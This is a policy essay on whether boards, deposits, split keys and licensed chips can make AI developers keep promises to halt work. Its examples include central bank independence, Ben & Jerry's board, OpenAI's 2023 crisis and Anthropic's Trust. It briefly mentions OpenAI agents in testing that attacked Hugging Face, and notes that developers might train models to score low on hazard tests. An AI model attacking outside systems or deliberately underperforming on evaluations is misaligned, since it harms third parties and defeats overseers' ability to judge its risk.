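Central banks are the best-studied boards of this kind. A government that sets interest rates itself wants the public to expect low inflation. But once workers and firms have agreed wages on that basis, a burst of inflation makes labour cheaper and raises output for a while, which is tempting before an election. Workers can foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the country then gets the inflation without the extra output, even if its government means well.

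Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In a simple version of his model, society's loss is

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, k is how far above normal society would like output to be, and λ is the weight society puts on output. Output rises when inflation exceeds what people expected, πᵉ, and also moves with shocks ε that average zero, so y = π − πᵉ + ε. A policymaker who sees the shock and takes expectations as given will choose

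π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

People foresee this, so expected inflation settles at λk, while average output stays at its normal level. A banker who puts less weight on output lowers average inflation but cushions shocks less. Suppose k is 2, society's own weight on output is 1, and shocks of +2 and −2 are equally likely.

| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
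|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society's) | 2 | −1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 8 |

The best central banker worries about inflation more than the public does but still cares about output. Similarly, members of a stopping board should weigh danger more heavily than the company does. People who wanted the work to end regardless of the evidence would make a worse board, because they would also block safe and useful research.

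McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, objected that delegation only moves the problem, since a government that can't keep its promise on inflation may not keep its promise to leave the banker alone. The temptation to override the banker is strongest after a bad shock. In the example, the banker with a weight of 0.25 would then allow inflation of 0.9 per cent, while the government, with wages already settled, would choose 2.25 per cent.

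The evidence that independence works looked very strong at first. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent a year. Spain and New Zealand, with some of the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent banks.

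However, Posen (1993) argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* that countries with a powerful lobby against inflation, especially in finance, tend to have both an independent central bank and low inflation. If he is right, a government without such a lobby would gain little by copying Germany's central bank law.

The law may also be a poor guide to how independent a board is in practice. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of central bank governors was a better predictor. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one.

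In a more recent example, Turkey's President Erdoğan dismissed the central bank's governor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal had raised interest rates. Ağbal was the third governor Erdoğan had dismissed in under two years. Inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022, although this was partly due to energy prices.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a close parallel from company law. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, wanted the political campaigning it was well known for to continue. The merger agreement, an exhibit in Cohen's *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), set up a board of eleven. Seven were independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever's American subsidiary chose one director. As sole shareholder, the subsidiary had to vote for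 the independent directors' candidates, and it could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing.

Ben & Jerry's independent board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for the board's side, says the board could also block the chief executive's decisions on new products, marketing and use of the trademark. It quotes a Unilever lawyer on why the arrangement was unusual: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." Food Online (2000) reported at the time that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

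For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board used these powers to resist cheaper ingredients and, according to the board's side, to prevent the closure of a factory in Vermont. These disputes cost Unilever, the parent company, relatively little. But in 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, which put Unilever under heavy political pressure.

In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee without the board's consent, which allowed the licensee to go on selling there. The board could veto actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, but Unilever made the sale itself. The independent directors sued in July, and in August a judge refused to block the deal. A settlement that December left the sale in place, but Unilever renewed its promise to respect the board's authority and agreed to give $5 million to organisations that the board's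 chair would name and $20 million to a group supporting Palestinian farmers.

The directors sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had censored statements about Gaza. By then Unilever had announced plans to separate its ice-cream division. In *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, van den Hoek (2025) notes that the announcement raised immediate doubts about the brand's future. Greenfield resigned in September 2025. He wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2025) that the independence promised in the agreement was gone.

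The new parent, Magnum, got around the removal clause within weeks of the separation. In December 2025 Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on directors' service (Jha, 2025, *Ben & Jerry's changes board governance rules*). The limit counted years already served, which made three directors ineligible, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The company also asked all directors to reaffirm their commitment to a code of conduct, according to its announcement on Barchart. *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that six of the board's eight members, including those three, had gone by late January, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

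In a statement quoted by Marrow in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, Magnum says the changes follow the merger agreement and ordinary good practice. Term limits are normal, and Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years' service as a reason to doubt a director's independence. But Magnum adopted this limit during a lawsuit with the directors it disqualified, and the effect was to dismiss them.

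In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the directors' claims. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he read the agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf over appointments and removals, though they could still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later the company named three new directors. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen says the company added them improperly, which it denies. By October the founders were exploring a deal to separate the brand from Magnum, which replied that the brand was not for sale, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. Cohen said all he could do was try to increase the public pressure.

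There is a case for letting someone remove directors like these. In court papers filed in September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive behaviour and of steering about $350,000 of foundation money to a non-profit she had founded. Her lawyer called the accusations part of a campaign to intimidate her, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), and no court has ruled on them. But if only board members can remove one another, an owner has little remedy when such accusations are true. Letting a court decide whether to remove a member for misconduct would provide a remedy without giving the owner that power.

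### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known confrontation between an AI company and its board, at OpenAI, took less than a week. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later created a company to raise money from investors. The non-profit's board controlled that company and owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity. OpenAI warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

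On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public.

Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who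 had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only one of the four directors who had dismissed him.

OpenAI's old board chose its own members, nobody outside could remove it, and it had the legal power to replace the chief executive. But it was poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. It also had no practical way to stop staff from leaving to continue the same work at Microsoft. Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the company was arranging a sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion.

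This was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop dangerous work, since the directors did not order any work to stop. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded in 2024 that the dismissal was not caused by worries about product safety or the pace of development. The staff letter also complained that the directors had never provided evidence for their allegations. The crisis shows that a board could not dismiss a popular leader without explaining why. The same employees might have reacted differently to published evidence that a particular model was dangerous.

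### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities' assets and could have challenged the change, but they agreed not to if OpenAI met certain conditions.

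One condition is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. Another is that the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. OpenAI must also notify Delaware of significant changes to its governance.

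These terms correct several weaknesses of 2023. The committee has a defined power over releases, which it can use without dismissing anyone, and two state officials have an interest in whether it survives. The appointment process is less secure, because the Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and at the time of the restructuring nearly all of that board's members were also directors of the company. Most of the directors who could replace a troublesome committee therefore also had to answer for the company's results.

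There is no public sign that the committee used its power in 2026. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the explanation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. The committee may have pressed for the delay in private, managers may have expected it to object, or it may have played no part.

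The committee's express power covers releases, but OpenAI's most serious problems in 2026 arose before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and the pause that followed the September incident was mainly a pause in training. A committee that can act only at the point of release could have prevented neither incident. Its right to require safeguards might also apply earlier, but the committee would then have to argue about its authority during an emergency.

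### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic divided these powers differently. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says they select members of its board and advise the company on the benefits and risks of AI. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

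The Trust's main power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a training run, they would have to persuade the directors or find and elect new ones, and the board would then have to instruct Amodei or replace him. This might work for a dispute lasting months, but it would be slow against a release planned for the following week.

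Anthropic's 2026 safety policy gives the trustees a more direct role when a model's risk is too high by Anthropic's own standards but the company wants to go ahead, partly because rivals' models already create most of the danger. According to Williams and Freund, the Trust and the board must then both approve the Risk Report that justifies the decision. This is the policy's closest equivalent to a veto, and it applies where an outside check is most useful. But managers decide whether their case relies on the argument about rivals, so they can avoid needing the Trust's approval by claiming that the risk is acceptable in itself. The company can also rewrite the policy, as it did in February.

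The Trust's terms also include a release rule. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe, because the structure was experimental. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic had not said how large the majorities had to be, so outsiders could not tell how easily investors might take away the trustees' powers.

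Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 changed who could assemble such a majority. Under its October prospectus, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC, while public investors and other holders of ordinary shares have 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If changing the Trust takes 75 per cent of all votes, and the founders' votes count towards that total, investors could never reach it without the founders, and the founders would need about half of the other votes. The Trust would then be much safer from a revolt by investors, but it would depend more on the people it is supposed to oversee.

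The prospectus also states that the voting rights of the Trust and the founders do not depend on their economic stake and will not shrink, UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports. It does provide for the Class T share passing to someone else or ceasing to exist, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility". In that case the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

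Because the Trust can elect most of the board, the Nasdaq stock exchange treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Neither of the two directors on its safety and risk committee works for the company; one heads the drug maker Novartis and the other is a former White House official.

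The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim that a costly pause surprised them, but it does not make a pause more likely.

Shareholders can also sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. Under Delaware law, plaintiffs must own at least 2 per cent of the shares in an unlisted public benefit corporation. In a listed one, they need 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic's listing, 2 per cent would have cost $30 billion, so going public allowed far more people to sue. But directors have wide discretion over how they balance profit and purpose, and someone harmed by an AI model cannot bring such a case without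 owning shares.

### Can a board stop a company that wants to continue?

The four AI and ice-cream bodies differ most in what they can order and in who can change their powers.

| | Ben & Jerry's board | OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | The independent directors choose their successors | The board itself | The Foundation's board | The trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
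| Who removes them? | On paper, only the independent directors | The board itself | The Foundation's board | The trustees, who vote on new terms |
| What do they get to know? | What directors normally see | Mostly what managers reported | The chair can attend company board meetings | Notice of some major decisions, and certain Risk Reports |
| What can they order? | A block on certain decisions by the chief executive | The chief executive's dismissal | Safeguards, or a halt to a release | A change of directors; they can also refuse some Risk Reports |
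| Who can rewrite their powers? | The owner changed the eligibility rules, and directors are contesting this | The board itself | The Foundation's board, within the states' conditions | Under the 2023 terms, a large shareholder majority |

None of these arrangements binds employees, investors or suppliers, and a sceptic can argue that their opposition would defeat any board. If a board halts a project for a year but the staff could join a rival and rebuild it in four months, the halt delays the work by four months at most, and the work then continues outside the board's control. In 2023, OpenAI's staff might have been able to rebuild quickly at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers.

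Financial commitments also limit a board's ability to halt development. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's liabilities for cloud computing at $750 billion. The founders' votes protect Anthropic from a shareholder revolt, but if it stopped earning revenue from new models for a year, it would still have to pay its suppliers. Directors who ordered a long halt might have to choose between restarting and defaulting.

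Staff may not always want to continue, contrary to what the sceptic assumes. The concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from OpenAI's researchers. A board that sides with worried employees is in a much stronger position than one whose decision surprises everybody.

A more modest defence of boards is that they need only delay a company long enough to tell people who can do more. An attorney general can ask a court for an order, for instance, and employees who read the evidence may refuse to work on the model. The monitors of AstraZeneca's vaccine trial had no control over the company, yet it published updated figures within three days of their public warning. OpenAI's old board won a five-day delay but disclosed almost nothing.

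A board can warn the public only if its members learn of the danger in time and are free to disclose it. Directors normally owe their company a duty of confidentiality, and a warning from the board of a listed company could cut its market value by billions within an hour. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust has a publicly known right to issue a warning that the company opposes. Unilever confirmed in the 2022 settlement that Ben & Jerry's board had authority over Ben & Jerry's public statements, but the board still ended up in court over whether it could issue them.

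Board members must also keep their seats after blocking a model. Suppose a board expects to review five models, one at a time, and the benefit of blocking each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If its members were secure, they would block every model with a benefit above zero. If they expect to lose their seats after one refusal, they should save it for a bad case and block the first model only if the benefit is above 0.74. The threshold then falls to 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50 for the next three models, and to zero for the last. Such a board would look complacent to outsiders even if its members were doing their best.

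Central banks deal with this through long terms. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed, so they have no reason to please anyone to win another term, and a government that dislikes a decision has to wait for their terms to end. An AI company could likewise guarantee that no member of its safety committee would be forced out within two years of ordering a halt, except for misconduct proved in court. It could also publish the committee's decision on each model it reviewed, including approvals. If managers kept withdrawing models shortly before a review, outsiders would then have some evidence that the committee's power to order a halt was having an effect even when unused.

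## Money, keys and chips placed beyond the developer's control

Magnum could push out Ben & Jerry's directors because it owned the company. An owner has much more trouble taking back something it has already handed over. Under escrow, someone leaves an asset, a key or a signed promise with a third party, who releases it only when a stated condition is met. House buyers do this with deposits, and some software companies do it with source code so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes out of business.

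A developer that promises to stop could put up money that it will lose if it continues. It could also give up sole control of the keys to its models, or of the chips that run them. The threat of losing money only makes continuing more expensive, while giving up sole control of the keys or chips could in principle make it impossible.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a developer would gain G by continuing past the point where it promised to stop, and that if it does, it will lose a deposit F with probability p. Continuing is then worth G − pF and stopping is worth nothing, so the deposit works only if

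pF > G, or F > G/p

If a developer would gain $5 billion by continuing and has an even chance of losing its deposit, the deposit must exceed $10 billion to deter it. A deposit of $6 billion is larger than the gain, but the developer would lose only $3 billion on average, so it would continue.

An even chance is less pessimistic than it sounds, because somebody has to notice the breach, the holder has to rule against the developer, and the ruling has to survive an appeal. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, p is only about 51 per cent.

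The holder may also take the deposit from a developer that kept its promise. If this happens with probability q, a developer that stops expects to lose qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > G. With q at 10 per cent, the deposit in the example must exceed $12.5 billion, and a developer that stops as promised still expects to lose $1.25 billion. Poor evidence therefore increases the deposit needed and gives an honest developer a good reason not to offer one.

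A deposit is expensive even if nobody ever claims it. If the escrow account pays 4 per cent and the developer could earn 15 per cent by investing in its own business, keeping $10 billion in escrow costs the developer $1.1 billion a year. A large company might be able to afford this, but a small one could not, so a compulsory deposit of this size would protect the largest developers from competition.

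The European Union's fines are much smaller. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion. If the company had an even chance of being fined that amount, the fine would deter it only from violations that would gain it less than $900 million. The maximum fine would reach $10 billion only for a company with revenue of more than $333 billion.

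Because the fine is linked to revenue, it grows with the company, unlike a fixed penalty. But it is based on the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue has since tripled would lose less than four days of its current revenue. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market may worry a developer more than the fine.

### Who should receive the money

The recipient of a forfeited deposit can weaken the arrangement by selling the developer a cheap waiver, the problem Schelling noticed in his house buyer's bet. It can also provoke a breach, or the appearance of one. If a rival would receive the $10 billion, raising the chance of forfeiture by ten percentage points would be worth $1 billion to it, and it could spend part of that on hostile experts or on bribing an employee.

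A regulator that keeps forfeited money has a motive to find breaches. The money could go to a charity instead, as it did when the Filipino smokers failed their tests, but a developer that admires or controls the charity loses much less than the full amount.

Schelling's remedy for waivers was to spread the stake among many people, which would also discourage them from provoking a breach. Ten billion dollars divided equally among some 340 million Americans is about $29 each, too little for anyone to bother provoking a breach or to care much about enforcement. A holder paid the same fee whichever way it ruled could handle enforcement without a financial interest in the outcome.

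### What happened to the coal companies' bonds

Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to make a deposit of this kind, called a bond, before they dig. The bond must be large enough to pay for restoring the land if the company fails to do it, and the regulator returns it when the restoration is finished. Most companies buy a surety bond, in which a separate firm promises to pay if the mining company does not. But the law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is a financially healthy company's own promise to pay.

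Three of the largest American coal producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds. In May 2015 Wyoming had told Alpha that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and must replace $411 million of these promises with firmer guarantees. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before doing so. Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15 per cent of the $411 million, and the mines kept operating.

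Outside guarantees replaced the Wyoming self-bonds as the companies came out of bankruptcy, which was lucky for the public. For months before that, the state had held little more than promises from companies that could not pay their debts. It also had a strong reason to be lenient, because pushing Alpha into liquidation would have eliminated jobs and left Wyoming with the land to restore.

A fine that a developer has yet to pay resembles a self-bond, which is a company's promise to pay without collateral. If a halt cuts off the revenue that a company needs to pay its suppliers, the company may be close to bankruptcy when the fine is due, and its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A deposit already held by a third party is much safer.

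### Bonds that were too small

Oil and gas companies on American federal land have to provide bonds backed by cash, securities or a surety firm. The government can therefore collect the money, but the bonds have been too small to cover cleanup. *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (Government Accountability Office, 2019) found that the bureau held an average of $2,122 in bonds per well. Plugging a well and restoring the site typically cost about $20,000 in low-cost cases and $145,000 in high-cost ones. About 84 per cent of the bonds that the auditors could match to wells would not have covered the work even if every well were a low-cost case.

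The minimum bonds dated from 1951 and 1960 and had never been adjusted for inflation. They also did not depend on how many wells a company had, and one bond covered 6,654 wells. As GAO pointed out, an operator has little financial reason to clean up promptly if the work costs more than the bond it would get back. By 2023 the average bond had risen to $3,873 per well, against an average clean-up cost of $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026). An operator that walked away would save about $67,000 a well, unless the government could make it or a previous owner pay.

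In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond for all of a company's wells in one state from $25,000 to $500,000. That may still be too low. A statewide bond covered 49 wells on average in 2018, so $500,000 would come to about $10,200 per well. In 2026 the Trump administration proposed returning the minimum to $25,000 (Groom, 2026, *US proposes to slash costs for energy drillers on federal lands*). Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that this would leave bonds $6.2 billion short of clean-up costs, although taxpayers would pay the full amount only if every operator defaulted.

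The bureau argues that lower minimums help small operators and that it would still demand higher bonds where necessary, according to Utah Public Radio's *Lower oil and gas bonds on federal land could cost taxpayers billions* (2026). It already had that power before 2019, but GAO found that 82 per cent of bonds were still at the minimum and that the bureau had failed to obtain about 84 per cent of the increases it proposed in 2016 and 2017. Officials explained that it was hard to get more money from companies already in financial trouble, as Wyoming had discovered with Alpha.

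New Mexico, by contrast, raised its minimum bond on state-owned land from as little as $10,000 to $150,000 in September 2026, the first increase in 40 years, KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports. The land office expected oil companies to sue, so it went to court first and asked a judge to confirm that it had the authority.

This history suggests collecting an AI developer's deposit early and adjusting the amount automatically. GAO noted that operators would have a reason to clean up sooner if their bond rose with each new well and fell with each one restored. Similarly, an AI developer's deposit could grow before each larger training run, and the developer could recover part of it once an assessor confirmed that the run had stayed within its limits.

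The deposit would be harder to set for an AI developer than for a well, where an engineer can estimate the cost of plugging the hole. An AI deposit has to exceed what the developer would gain by continuing. Only the developer has a good idea of that gain, and would have a strong incentive to understate it.

### Splitting a key

A developer can encrypt its model weights so that nobody can use them without a key, then divide the key among several holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key is the number 7, the developer can choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and give the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) to three different holders. Any two holders can work out the line and find the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. A curve that takes three points to determine requires three holders,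 and so on. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one holder's share gives no hint of the key.

The number of shares needed to unlock a model determines how easily the holders can stop the work. If the model needs three of five shares, three holders must refuse before it stops, and a developer with two shares needs only one outsider's help to continue. Requiring four shares lets any two holders stop it, but if two holders lose their shares, the model is locked permanently.

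Outsiders have controlled some important keys in this way for years. ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, uses a master key to certify the top of the domain name system, and since 2010 at least three of seven volunteers from the internet community have had to be present for anyone to use it. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one of these ceremonies by several days. The delay did no harm because ICANN plans the ceremonies well in advance, but such delays would disrupt a developer that needed signatures every day.

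Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to its model weights as part of its ASL-3 protections. This helps against a single dishonest employee, but it cannot hold the company to a promise, because its leaders can instruct both people to approve access. No frontier developer appears to have given an outsider a share of the key.

Copying is the main weakness of any plan that gives outsiders the keys to a model's weights. Encryption protects the weights only until a chip decrypts them to run or train the model. If staff can read the chip's memory at that point, they can save a copy and use it even if the key holders later refuse access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, whereas breaking a limit on training would require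 compromising a large number of chips.

Splitting control of computing power is more promising because chips, unlike files, can't simply be copied. Several researchers have proposed that large training runs should start only after every required party has signed a cryptographic approval. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rated this one speculative because it has no prototype. The proposal's advocates haven't settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen if one doesn't respond.

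### Chips that need a fresh licence

An approval at the start of a run does not help if the danger appears halfway through. A chip that needs regular permission to keep working would apply the logic of a sunset clause to hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks sit throughout each chip, each controlling some essential part of it. Every block goes through the same cycle:

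1. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever issues licences.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a machine in an unknown, shielded building. To defeat the design, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

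Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre. A halt would therefore take days. An owner who saw it coming could delay it further by running the chips more slowly, because each licence covers a set number of operations. A softer version, which Ansari credits to the research organisation RAND, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

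Under any such design, a thief could use the signing key to unlock every chip, and anyone who destroyed all copies of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring a quorum of independent parties to sign, which again raises the question of who those parties should be.

### Commitments that the owner cannot revoke

A licence gives someone else power over the developer's chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, flexHEG, that would also let a developer bind itself. A second processor would check everything that passed into or out of the AI chip. Both would be sealed in an enclosure that wiped their secret keys if anyone tried to open it, and could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

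The owner of such chips could commit them to a rule for a fixed period, such as never taking part in a training run above a certain size. The owner could not revoke the rule during that period, and could use the chips to prove to other companies or governments that the commitment existed without revealing what else the chips were doing. This is unusually close to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, and it doesn't rely on a person who could lose their nerve or be removed from their job.

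Renewing a commitment well before it expires would give rivals warning of an exit. Suppose a developer commits its chips for twelve months and always renews when six months remain. Its rivals can then count on at least six more months of restraint, even if they have just seen it miss a renewal. By contrast, the Soviet Union gave two days' notice in 1961 that it would resume nuclear tests. The notice period should be longer than rivals need to prepare a response, but a longer period also makes the developer wait longer to correct a badly chosen rule.

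The trigger would have to be something a chip can measure. Processors can count operations, but they cannot detect whether a model has become dangerous. They could run a standard test during training and stop if the score was too high, but Petrie and colleagues concede that it is a very difficult open problem to prevent developers from training models to do badly on such tests. A developer could also train several smaller models, each within a limit on operations, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues think this would weaken the limit but not make it useless, because systems built from smaller models tend to be less capable.

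Proving that a developer did no secret training requires accounting for all of its chips' capacity. If the recorded jobs add up to that capacity, none was left for a secret run. But the proof covers only the chips in the scheme. A developer that commits 100,000 chips and secretly trains on 50,000 others has technically kept its commitment, so outsiders would also need a reliable register of who owns which chips.

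### What exists so far

The arrangements most useful for a halt are generally the least developed. The table draws mainly on Ansari's ratings.

| Arrangement | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data centre inspections, export controls, refusing cloud customers | In use or ready to use |
| Locating a chip by timing its replies | Feasible soon in software |
| Proving what a chip has computed | Commercial chips have some of the parts, but cannot yet do it for a frontier training run |
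| Licences that expire, and off-switches | Detailed designs, but years of development still needed |
| Commitments that an owner cannot revoke | Part of the flexHEG design, which nobody has fully built |
| Training runs that need several signatures | An idea without a prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and that the chips would then need another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, when the review came out, the chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would include expiring licences and built-in limits on computing, but they acknowledge that the measures requiring new hardware need more research and investment.

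American law may soon require a much more modest mechanism. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not comment, and Foster said its staff had put nothing in writing. If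 he is right, outsiders should be somewhat cautious about industry claims about what chips cannot do.

The Chip Security Act would not help anyone stop a training run. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the measure and quotes its clause stating that nothing in the act requires a "kill switch", which supporters evidently thought they needed to rule out.

### Tampering and older chips

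Secure hardware has a discouraging history. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke into SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive computing, by exploiting subtle effects such as changes in voltage. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of hardware that nobody can open. That standard is reasonable if somebody will inspect the hardware and punish whoever tampered with it, but it gives up much of the appeal of a device that needs no human enforcement.

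A manufacturer could also build a secret weakness into its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices, which would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one flawed chip if there were 1,000 of them. The chance rises to more than 99 per cent if there are 5,000 flawed chips, but is 0.1 per cent if there is only one. Such inspections could therefore protect a limit on large training runs quite well, but would do little to stop someone leaking a model through a single bad chip.

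Chips already sold are harder to deal with, because they have no such mechanism and will keep working for years. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and hope that owners could return some of them for refitting. They expect good coverage, because a few large companies own most of the chips, but accept that nobody could prove that a government had no secret data centre.

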